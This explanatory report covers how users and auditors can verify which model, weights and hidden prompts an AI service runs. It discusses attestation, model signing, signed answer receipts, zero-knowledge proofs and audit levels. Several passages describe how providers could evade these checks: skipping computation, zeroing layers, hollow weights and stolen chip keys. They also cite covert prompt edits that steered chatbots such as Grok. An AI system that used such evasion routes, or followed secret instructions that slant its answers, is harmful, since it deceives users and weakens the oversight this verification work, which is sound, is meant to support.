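Secure hardware can give a user's device good evidence of which software a server is running, and a provider can extend that evidence to the weights and the system prompt. The large services that use secure hardware today mainly aim to keep messages private, so they reveal much less about which model is answering. Signed records show who made a claim about a model and that nobody has altered the claim since, but the claim may still be false.

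Unlike comparing answers, both methods need the provider's cooperation. But they can check a single request, so a user doesn't have to ask hundreds of questions and look for a pattern.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets a phone or computer check the software on a distant server before sending it anything. WhatsApp uses it for AI features such as message summaries. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the process in detail. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

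1. When the server starts, a security processor inside its AMD chip hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the startup files.
2. The startup files contain the expected hash of the rest of the operating system and check that it matches. The operating system then checks every program, model and prompt it loads against a log kept by Cloudflare, an outside company.
3. The user's phone connects and sends a random number. The server creates a new pair of keys for the connection.
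4. The security processor signs a report that contains the startup hash and the firmware version. The report also includes fingerprints of the new public key, the phone's random number and the log entries. The signing key is unique to the chip, and AMD vouches for it.
5. The phone checks the signatures from AMD and Cloudflare, looks for its own random number, and makes sure that nothing on the list has expired or been withdrawn.
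6. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the messages for that server and sends them. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The random number stops a provider from replaying a report that it recorded before changing the software. Including the public key stops the provider from using an unmodified server to produce the report while another machine receives the messages. The hashes also depend on each other. Anyone who alters the operating system must also alter the startup files to accept it, and that changes the hash the chip signs.

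A phone also has to reject genuine software that is out of date. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security company NCC Group, found that an attacker could have kept using an old system image with known flaws indefinitely. Meta fixed this. Log entries now expire after weeks for the base system and months for models, and Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn items every three hours.

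### What the chip's report has to cover

Attestation covers only what the system hashes. Suppose the shoe shop's assistant ran on a server like this but fetched its system prompt from a database after startup. An employee could add "never mention refunds" to the prompt, and the chip would sign the same report as before. The report would be accurate, but the customer would have no way of knowing about the new instruction.

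| Part | What to hash | What could otherwise change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every model file the server loads, including fine-tuning add-ons | The model, or its numerical precision |
| System prompt | The template and the program that fills it in | The instructions |
| Filters | The classifier's weights, rules and thresholds | What the service blocks |
| Router | Its rules and every model it can choose | Which model takes a request |
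| Settings | Sampling, effort and steering values | The style or quality of the answers |
| Search results and other retrieved text | Only the program that fetches them | Instructions hidden in a web page |

Meta handles late loading by hashing each item as it arrives and adding it to the attestation. Its log has separate categories for prompts, models, integrity-check thresholds and a list of trending topics.

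Nobody can log web search results in advance. When WhatsApp's AI searches the web, it sends up to five short, unencrypted queries per message to Meta's ordinary servers, and the results go into the model's input. Users can look up the queries and sources afterwards, but the attestation doesn't cover the content of those pages.

A hash is also less informative for a closed model. With an open-weight model, a user can compare the hash in the attestation with the hash the developer published. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private and logs only their hashes, so outsiders could count how often a prompt changed but could not read it.

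Even that would improve on a repository that staff update by hand. If Grok had run on servers like these in July 2025, the instruction missing from xAI's published prompts would have left a log entry that matched nothing in the repository. The log would not reveal an instruction like the one telling WhatsApp's support bot not to recommend regulators, because it would record only the hash of a prompt that nobody outside the company could read.

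Software can also match its hash and still have security holes, so a matching hash is only reassuring if someone competent has examined the software. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that whoever controlled the host machine could take over the protected one through environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. Meta fixed the problem before launch.

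### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts each request so that it can be read only by servers whose attested software matches a release in a public transparency log.

Apple also lets outsiders inspect that software. It promises to publish the image of every production build, including the operating system and applications, within 90 days of logging it. A bad release could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders saw it, but Apple couldn't publish a harmless image in its place because the log would already contain the bad release's hash. Researchers can also run a slightly modified version of the software on their own Macs, read some of the security-critical source code and earn rewards for reporting flaws.

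Apple left out remote logins and debugging tools, which administrators of ordinary servers use to fix problems and could also use to read data. The servers run only code from a list that Apple has signed, and nobody can add to the list while a server is running.

This is strong evidence about privacy, but there is less evidence about which model is running. Each request from a device specifies a model, and the servers protect model files from tampering in the same way as code. But Apple's promise to publish covers executable software, and users have no reference weights for its models. According to a contents list reproduced by ConductAtlas, Apple's security guide also has a section on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour between restarts. To verify the model's instructions, a researcher would have to find out whether those assets include them and whether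 the log covers them.

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that the service would expand to Google's data centres (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). CIO Dive (2026) lists the hardware as Google's Titan security chip, Intel processors and the Nvidia GPUs that do most of the model's calculations. Apple's new models also use the technology behind Google's Gemini. An iPhone can check the software on the server, but the check doesn't show how much of the model came from Google.

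Several chip makers are involved, so Apple can avoid relying on just one. It requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Someone who stole one vendor's signing key would still need the other's. According to InfoQ (2026), the Google servers were in preview as of July, and Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year.

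### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google is the clearest example of a frontier developer running its own models in protected hardware. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini this way for features on users' devices.

The important difference from Apple's design is that a Google user's device relies on Google to check the attestation. The device encrypts data with a public key built into its software, and Google's central systems let a server use the matching secret key only after checking the server. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, concluded that this gives good protection against rogue employees, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still get around it by authorising a modified server. They thought this was unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips that run the model.

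That is a reasonable compromise for privacy, but it's much less useful for verifying the model, because Google is the organisation the user wants to check. Google publishes hashes of the application software in a ledger, but these don't show which version of Gemini answered or what instructions it had. In November 2025, Google was planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

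With WhatsApp, the user's phone checks the chip's report itself. The system also runs Incognito Chat, a private chat with Meta's AI, according to PPC Land. Two security companies reviewed the system in 2025. In one review, Hess and colleagues reported 28 problems, eight of them serious. Meta fully fixed six of the serious problems and partly fixed the other two. In the other review, Bakos Lang and colleagues reported 21 problems and counted 16 as fixed by the end of their review.

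Users still have to trust several companies. Outsiders couldn't rebuild WhatsApp's server images from public source code, so researchers had to analyse compiled programs, which makes hidden behaviour harder to find. Cloudflare maintains the log, but its contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. Meta describes the log as a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, so Cloudflare's honesty matters more. Bakos Lang and colleagues think the risk to its reputation is ultimately what deters Cloudflare from helping Meta cheat.

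| Service | Who checks the chip's report | Evidence of privacy | Evidence of model identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Strong, with software images that anyone can inspect | Partial: the servers protect model files, but users have no reference weights |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google | Good against rogue employees, but not against Google itself | Little that a user can check |
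| WhatsApp's Private Processing | The user's phone | Strong, if Meta and Cloudflare don't collude | Partial: the model and prompt match logged hashes, but their contents are secret |

### Attacks on the hardware

All of these services rely on the chip to keep its signing key secret. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The researchers placed cheap devices between the processor and its memory to observe or manipulate the encrypted data passing between them. In some cases they recovered the keys that Intel chips use to sign attestations.

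Someone with a stolen key can sign a report describing trustworthy software while running something else, and the user's phone will accept the report. The chip makers replied that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Hess and colleagues had already warned Meta that AMD's protection doesn't cover advanced physical attacks, such as tampering with memory.

The chip makers' position makes sense if the attacker is a remote hacker. It is much less reassuring when a user wants to check the provider, because the provider owns the machines and can take one apart in private.

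Providers can reduce the risk by accepting only known machines. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's attestation wasn't tied to Meta's own servers, so a key stolen from a suitable AMD chip elsewhere might have worked. Meta now lists authorised machines in the log. This makes it harder for outsiders to impersonate a server but doesn't stop Meta from tampering with its own. To address tampering by Meta, Hess and colleagues recommended enclosures that reveal tampering, records of who has handled each chip and, eventually, outside checks of physical security.

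Apple already does some of this. It takes high-resolution images of the components, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor further checks at the data centre. It also hides users' identities from the systems that assign servers, so that an attacker who compromises one server can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it.

Nvidia's H100 GPU, which Meta's guide describes, doesn't encrypt its own memory or the fast links between GPUs. Meta says the speed of those links and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them offer some protection. The newer Blackwell GPUs, which Nvidia says Apple is using on Google's servers, can encrypt the links.

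The protection slows processing only slightly. In 2024 benchmarks of the H100, the slowdown was below 7% for typical language-model requests and close to zero for the largest models. Most of it came from encrypting data sent between the main processor and the GPU. Privacy rules can require extra computation. For example, WhatsApp's servers don't keep intermediate results between requests, so they have to reprocess the earlier part of a conversation each time. Proofs that don't rely on a trusted chip need far more computation.

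### Signing models and their ingredients

Hardware attestation can show that a server loaded a file with a particular hash, but not what that file is. The developer can identify the file by signing a record that links the hash to a specific model.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models. The developer's software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can check that every file matches the signed manifest.

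An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as datasets, software and earlier models. The list also needs to be signed. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out that files in SPDX 2.3, a common format, are unsigned, so an attacker could change both a component and its listed hash.

C2PA is an industry standard best known for recording how someone made or edited a photo. It can also describe models. The record for a fine-tuned model lists two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each with its hash and possibly its own record. If every developer in the chain kept such records, the shop could trace its model back through each version to the original. The model's answers can have records too, with a link to the model and even the prompt.

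*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes making companies check such records before they use a model. Developers would sign claims about how they trained the model, covering the data, code, settings and computing environment, and about how to use it safely, such as what permissions it needs. The company's software would check the signatures, scan the files for malicious code, and then allow, quarantine or block the model.

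In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site. Its file format can run hidden code when someone opens it. The software quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so the team can convert it to a safer format or ask for a signed version. Tan and colleagues haven't tested the proposal yet, and they acknowledge that scanning files can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor in the weights.

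None of these signatures proves that a claim is true. A developer could sign an incomplete list of its training data, or documentation that contains a mistake, like the documentation for Pythia 2.8B deduped.

A signature makes it harder to deny having made a claim or to revise it quietly. OpenAI appears to have quietly revised its training summary for GPT-5.5. A signed false statement is also useful evidence for a regulator or a court.

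### Receipts for individual answers

A signed model file doesn't show where a particular answer came from. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that providers attach a signed receipt to every API response, linking the customer's request to the answer.

Long answers usually arrive in pieces, so the receipt has to cover their order as well as their content. AEX starts with a hash of the request, $c_0$, and updates it as each piece arrives:

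$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, h_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $h_i$ is the hash of piece $i$ and its position, and $\|$ joins two values. The provider signs the final result.

A toy version multiplies the previous value by ten, adds the new piece's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the request gives a starting value of 2 and the pieces are 3, 5 and 8, the values are 23, 41 and 30, so the provider signs 30. Swapping the first two pieces would give 16, and losing the last one would give 41, so the customer would notice either change. Because the starting value comes from the request, nobody can reuse the receipt for a different question.

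Signed receipts would be most useful against dishonest resellers. The reseller that charged for GPT-5 and apparently returned answers from a small open model couldn't have produced OpenAI's signature for them. A customer can also have the receipt cover settings they deliberately left out of the request, which would expose a reseller that added one. Resellers with a legitimate reason to change a request or an answer could sign a receipt for the change.

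The receipt offers much less protection against the provider. Guan says it doesn't prove which weights the provider used or rule out a hidden prompt. A provider could run a cheaper model and sign the result. AEX is still a prototype that Guan has tested only in a local simulation, and providers would have to adopt it.

Guan suggests that a trusted execution environment could sign the receipts. If the chip's report also covered the weights and the system prompt, the shoe shop's customer could connect the answer about worn shoes to the hashes of the model and instructions on that server. The customer would still have to trust that the chip keeps its key secret and that someone has inspected the software.

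## Can the computation behind each answer be checked?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can check, with fairly little computation, whether a provider used them to produce a particular answer. Customers of closed models don't have the weights, so they would need a cryptographic proof. Researchers can now produce such proofs for very large models, but this takes dozens of times as much computation as running the model. No existing system covers everything.

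Unlike chip attestation, these methods don't depend on a hardware maker keeping its keys secret, because they check the calculation itself.

### Why honest machines disagree

The simplest check would be to run the same prompt again and compare the text, which should match at temperature zero. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that in practice the answers often differ, even when people run an open model on their own hardware.

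The same rounding that makes training hard to repeat can also make a model's answers differ between runs. On a busy server, the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, can also depend on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. If one machine writes "hats" where another writes "socks", everything after that word can differ too. A useful check therefore has to tolerate rounding noise but still detect when a cheaper model has been substituted.

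### Checking with the weights in hand

*TOPLOC* (2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and stores the coefficients of a curve through them.

With only two values, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the largest values are 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5. The line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, so the provider sends only the numbers 2 and 1. The verifier runs the reference weights on the same text and might find 7.02 and 10.97 at those positions, differences small enough to be rounding noise. A different model would probably have other values there, or have its largest values elsewhere.

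The real fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Storing all the last-layer activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take about a thousand times as much space. Checking an answer is faster than generating it, because the verifier already has the full text and can process it in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

DiFR, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues proposed in 2025, can check the choice of tokens instead. The provider and verifier share a random seed, so the verifier can repeat the random draw that picks each token. Suppose the model scores "socks" at 2.00 and "hats" at 1.90, and the seed adds 0.30 to "socks" and 0.45 to "hats". "Hats" wins by 2.35 to 2.30, and it still wins if the verifier's scores are off by 0.01. When two tokens nearly tie, the verifier will sometimes get a different winner, but the provider's token then loses only narrowly. If the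 provider runs a 4-bit copy of the model, the scores shift more, so its tokens lose more often and by wider margins.

According to Song, DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. Customers get a much weaker signal from comparing text alone.

Another method, SVIP, trains a separate detection model on the activations. It misses fewer than 5% of model substitutions. It also wrongly flags fewer than 3% of answers from the promised model, so one flagged answer is not enough evidence to accuse a provider.

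Verde takes a different approach and removes the rounding differences. Its software forces every machine to calculate in the same order, so honest machines get identical results down to the last bit. A customer gives the same job to several providers. If their results differ, a referee finds the error as follows:

1. Each provider commits to its intermediate results.
2. The referee compares the results halfway through the calculation. If they match, the providers first disagreed in the second half, and otherwise in the first half.
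3. The referee keeps halving the range until only one operation is left. For a million operations, this takes about 20 rounds.
4. The referee performs that one operation and sees who got it wrong.

Verde needs no tolerance, so rounding can't cause a false alarm. But at least one provider must be honest, and fixing the order of operations slows 32-bit calculations on a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

A customer of a closed model can't use any of these methods. The verifier needs the weights, the full input (including any hidden prompt) and sometimes the seed, and the developer keeps all of these private. Verde also needs several independent providers that run the same model.

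### Proving an answer without showing the weights

To use zero-knowledge proofs, the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, it then proves that every layer's output follows from that layer's input and the committed weights. *NanoZK* (2026) does this with a separate proof for each layer and a chain of hashes that joins them, so the provider can't take one layer's result from a different calculation. Several machines can work on the layers at once, and checking the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds.

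Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to combine the columns on each side. On the right, this gives 19 + 2×22 = 63 and 43 + 2×50 = 143. On the left, the second matrix gives 5 + 2×6 = 17 and 7 + 2×8 = 23. Multiplying the first matrix by these gives 17 + 2×23 = 63 and 3×17 + 4×23 = 143, so the two sides match. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the right side would have given 145 instead of 143.

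Multiplying two matrices with 4,000 rows and columns takes 64 billion individual multiplications, while this check takes 48 million. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of the idea, so that the verifier doesn't have to see the matrices. The provider has to commit to its results before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose errors that cancel out.

### Whole numbers in the proof, decimals on the server

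Like proofs of training, these proofs use integers in place of the floating-point numbers (rounded decimals) that providers normally use. The integer version of the model behaves similarly to the original, but not identically.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia text. The effect on usefulness seems smaller, since the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

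A provider could serve the integer version, in which case the proof matches the service exactly but customers get a slightly worse model. Otherwise, it could keep serving the ordinary version and find that many honest answers don't match the proof. Suppose the two versions disagree on 6.8% of tokens and the disagreements are independent. The chance that they agree on an entire 100-token answer is

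$$0.932^{100} \approx 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100. An honest provider would fail almost every time.

### What the proofs cost

Proving a language model's computation used to be practical only for tiny models. ZKML, an early system, took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove a run of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. zkLLM, from 2024, could prove a run of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights in 803 seconds on one GPU. For the 7-billion-weight version, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured 388 seconds to make the proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

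Anthropic released a much larger system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. The company demonstrated it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights, rather than on Claude. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to generate a proof as a GPU normally takes to process the same text as a prompt. Pogorelec (2026) gives nearly the same range, 70 to 95, in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Generating text takes longer per token than reading it, so the multiple should be lower for a request with a long answer.

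FlashProve hides the weights, and each proof is about 19 megabytes. But Solberg, who built a competing system, points out that by default a proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow up to 1,024 tokens of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random sampling, and if a provider cuts an answer short, the proof still passes for the shorter answer. FlashProve can use one commitment for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million proofs at 24 per batch, which a popular chatbot could use up quickly.

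Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped. It can process 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU for about 6 cents. This takes 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as Sable's own integer model takes to compute the same tokens. However, Sable doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. Sable therefore suits open models, where an auditor could recompute the commitment from the published weights.

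Providers can save much computation by proving only part of the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to a full record of the calculation, then reveals only a few values along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds for the 7-billion-weight Llama model, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. The guarantee is weaker because it assumes that different models leave recognisably different records. The method also doesn't keep the revealed values private from the verifier.

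### FlashProve-Next

Song's FlashProve-Next, also from November 2026, combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs and lets the provider keep using floating-point numbers. Despite the name, Song is an independent researcher and not part of Anthropic's team. The system works like this:

1. The provider publishes a model ID, a short value that commits it to the weights, their number format, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the permitted rounding errors. A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed.
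2. A customer sends a request with a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old answer and its proof.
3. The model answers as usual while the software records the numbers going into and out of each matrix multiplication.
4. When the answer is finished, the provider commits to the record and the visible answer.
5. A hash of those commitments picks random blocks of the calculation and random generated tokens.
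6. The provider proves that each chosen block is correct within the permitted error, and that each chosen token follows the sampling rule. The proof doesn't reveal which blocks or tokens these were.

Every proof shows that the input included the committed hidden prompt, so a provider that swaps in another prompt fails the check no matter which blocks the hash picks.

The permitted error depends on the operation. If the exact result is 3.15, the nearest number in a common 16-bit format is 3.15625, an error of 0.00625. Song's rule permits an error of about 0.0123 for storing that number. Each check starts from the inputs the provider recorded, so rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next. Song wants honest answers to pass every time, partly because a failed proof would reveal something about the hidden calculation.

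In tests on five models, errors in honest runs never exceeded the limits in about 3.8 million blocks and rows of numbers. When Song rounded Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to 4 bits, the typical errors in the affected blocks were hundreds of times too large. Simulated 8-bit rounding produced errors at least 55 times too large. By contrast, customers who compare only the text can barely detect 8-bit copies.

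Song slightly exaggerates in describing the service as running unmodified. A provider would have to adopt Song's sampling rule and change the default settings of PyTorch, a standard AI library. Those defaults produced errors up to 39 times the limit. In tests on a model with 4 billion weights, recording the calculation reduced throughput by another 1% to 13%.

### How many random checks are enough?

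Song divides the work into three pools: the calculations for the input, the calculations for the generated text, and the choice of tokens. With a single pool, a provider could easily cheat on the answer. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the answer accounts for only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could generate the whole answer with a model that needs less computation, and most of the work in the pool would still be correct.

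By default, the system makes 105 random checks in each pool. If half the computation in a pool is wrong, each check has a 50% chance of missing it, so the chance that they all miss is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{105} = 2^{-105} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-32}$$

The chance of success on a single attempt is set as low as $2^{-105}$ because a dishonest provider can try more than once. The commitment includes a random value that determines which blocks are selected, so the provider could keep changing it until the selection avoids the bad ones. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts over the life of the service, which brings the chance of success to at most $2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$, or about one in two trillion.

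The guarantee applies only when at least half of a pool is wrong. Song warns that a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still be accepted. That is a fair description of what the guarantee leaves out, but a provider that skipped 49% would need about $2^{102}$ attempts on average to get past the checks. The practical risk comes from smaller amounts of cheating:

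| Share of a pool that counts as wrong | Chance that 105 checks all miss it | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 220 |
| 10% | 0.0016% | 64,000 |
| 20% | 0.000000007% | 15 billion |
| 50% | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁰% | 4 × 10³¹ |

A computer can easily make 64,000 attempts, so a determined provider could probably escape detection at 10%. Guaranteeing detection at that level would take 2,073 checks across the three pools instead of 315, and the proofs would require about 6.6 times as much work.

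Alternatively, the customer or an auditor can supply the random value that selects the checks after the provider has committed to its record. The provider then can't preview the selection, so fewer checks are enough. With 51 checks per pool, a provider that gets 10% of a pool wrong has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. But someone has to keep the provider's commitment and send the provider the random value for every answer, or the provider could start again after an unlucky draw.

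Some shortcuts skip a lot of computation but leave few errors for the checks to find. In one of Song's tests, a cheat skipped half the layers and recorded zeros as the inputs to the missing calculations. Zero times any weight is zero, so those blocks passed. The cheat saved 38% of the computation, but only about 0.01% counted as wrong. Song closed this loophole by also checking the blocks that each chosen block depends on, up to three steps back.

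A more elaborate version still works in theory. A provider could erase the model's record of the prompt partway through the layers. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while only about 4% of that work would count as wrong. Song leaves this out of the guarantee because no ordinary shortcut works this way, which is a good reason to think nobody does it now. But a dishonest provider would have an incentive to try it once customers relied on these proofs. Song hasn't measured how much it would damage the answers.

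### What Song has tested

The largest model for which Song has produced a proof with enough checks to be convincing has 0.6 billion weights. That test used 51 checks per pool and a random value from outside. Producing the answer took 5.5 seconds, while making the proof took 450 seconds of GPU time, or 570 seconds with preparation. Checking the proof took 10.8 seconds on an ordinary processor.

An earlier version with 105 checks per pool took 3,878 seconds on a smaller GPU, about a thousand times as long as generating the answer. That answer had only ten visible tokens, after 116 tokens of hidden reasoning. Song also reports a verification time of 10 milliseconds for a small test calculation, not a model's answer.

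Song tested 13 ways of cheating with the 0.6-billion-weight model, including using 4-bit weights, skipping layers and altering the hidden prompt. The verifier rejected all 13 and accepted the answer computed honestly. This is encouraging, though someone looking for weaknesses in the system might have chosen other attacks.

The tests on larger models covered much less. For a model with 4 billion weights, Song proved a full reply in 160 seconds, but with only six random checks. For one with 30 billion weights, the test covered 64 small pieces of the calculation. The proof took 1.5 seconds, but it revealed those weights and didn't connect the calculation to the answer.

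| System | Largest full test | Proving cost | Hides the weights | Covers hidden prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | Yes | No |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times its own integer model | No | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 71 to 93 times prompt processing | Yes | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | About 103 times the answer | By design | Yes |

Because proofs take so much computation, Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers, which would roughly double the total computation. The provider would commit to every answer before learning which ones it had to prove. Like replaying 1% of training steps, this would probably expose widespread cheating but miss a single bad answer.

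Several parts of the design are unfinished. Song has no complete argument that the faster version keeps the weights secret, which is why the table says "by design". The proofs also don't yet hide every kind of model architecture, and the computer needs about 100 gigabytes of memory even for the 0.6-billion-weight model. Song used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify much of the underlying theory, but hasn't yet linked all of it to the code that produces the proofs. The first version doesn't cover filters that run as separate models, summaries of hidden reasoning or sampling settings chosen by the customer.

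### What the customer still wouldn't know

A proof that an answer came from the committed weights doesn't show that those weights are any good. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), in which a provider commits to a model that looks enormous but consists largely of zeros or simple patterns. The model takes little computation to run, and the provider can give a valid proof for every answer. A customer therefore also needs reason to believe that the committed weights belong to the model they meant to buy.

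The same problem applies to hidden prompts. A FlashProve-Next proof shows that the model received the committed prompt, but it doesn't reveal the prompt's text, and the system doesn't require the provider to publish it. If xAI had committed to the instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk, Grok's answers would have passed every check.

Editing a hidden prompt produces a new model ID, so customers would see that something had changed, as with WhatsApp's logged hashes. But Song makes prompt updates and weight updates look the same, to protect the provider's secrets.

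The proof is also of little use to the shoe shop's customer, because checking it requires the full request that the provider received, including the shop's system prompt. The shop can use the proof to check the provider, but unless it shares that request, its customers have to trust the shop about the instructions it added.

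## Which outside bodies can check what users cannot?

Auditors with access to a company's records, servers and staff could check most of what users can't see, but audits rarely go that deep today. The European Commission has had the power to examine general-purpose models since August 2026, but requests for information are the only steps it is publicly known to have taken so far. In the United States, audits are still voluntary.

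### What an auditor can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) report in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside auditors of leading private models had mostly seen only the models' answers. This "black-box" access puts an auditor in much the same position as a user with a lot of time. If a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. The auditor is also unlikely to find a backdoor, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

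*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this shows how the system actually behaves. That is a good reason not to rely on documents alone, but the argument assumes the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A company could treat a known auditor differently, so auditors should also test through ordinary customer accounts.

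White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. Sample conversations can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If a classifier can't predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that is stronger evidence that the model's answers won't depend on the user's politics.

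An auditor can't determine the training data from the weights. For that, Casper and colleagues say the auditor needs "outside-the-box" access, which includes documents, code, datasets, deployment details and the company's own test results. These records would also include system prompts and routing rules, so an auditor would learn more about data and prompts from them than from the weights. An auditor with both the records and the weights could also recompute individual answers.

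### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance based on these kinds of access. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits. Several other contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from the proposal.

The levels concern safety and security in general, so the table's entries on data, prompts and runtime modifications are inferred from the access each level provides.

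| Access | Training data | System prompts | Runtime modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Can find traces of some texts | Can test a suspected prompt | Can detect large changes but not explain them |
| Weights and internals | Can find traces more easily | Can't see them | Can recompute an answer if given the full input |
| Level 1 (limited) | Relies on the company's statements | Can read what the company provides, but not confirm that it is live | Can switch filters off in a test version |
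| Level 2 (moderate) | Can check samples, but not whether the list is complete | Can compare documents, sampled records and staff interviews | Can check that the audited model matches the deployed one |
| Level 3 (high) | Can detect most undeclared training | Can follow edits as they happen | Can detect most changes through continuous monitoring |
| Level 4 (very high) | Can confirm it, barring new ways to cheat | Can confirm them, with the same reservation | Can confirm them, with the same reservation |

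A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks. The auditor tests several versions of a model with the safety filters on and off, but accepts most of what the company says about training without checking it.

At level 2, which takes months, the auditor sees parts of the training data and samples of the training logs, and repeats some of the company's own tests. The auditor also builds a statistical signature of the audited model to check that customers are getting the same one. Outsiders run similar tests on a service's answers, but the auditor has a better reference copy. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't lying.

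A Level 3 audit lasts for years and gives the auditor all the training data and the right to examine any system or decision. The auditor could detect an edit like the one that made Grok talk about "white genocide" in May 2025 as soon as someone made it. Level 4 adds hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers. Auditors would also take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend Level 4 for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

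They estimate, with great uncertainty, that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 at least $1 million, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, and thought both might be ready in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. But level 2 isn't designed to catch deliberate concealment, so a company could pass while hiding a dataset or a prompt.

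### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 92 of the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can do this to assess compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks.

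These powers could give the Commission much more information than the public summaries of training data do. Providers must document where their training data came from and how they selected it, and the Commission can ask to see that documentation. It could also compare a provider's system prompt with the one in the provider's report under the code of practice. The Commission generally could not use these powers to obtain the shoe shop's own prompt, because they apply to providers of models, not to businesses that build a support chat on one.

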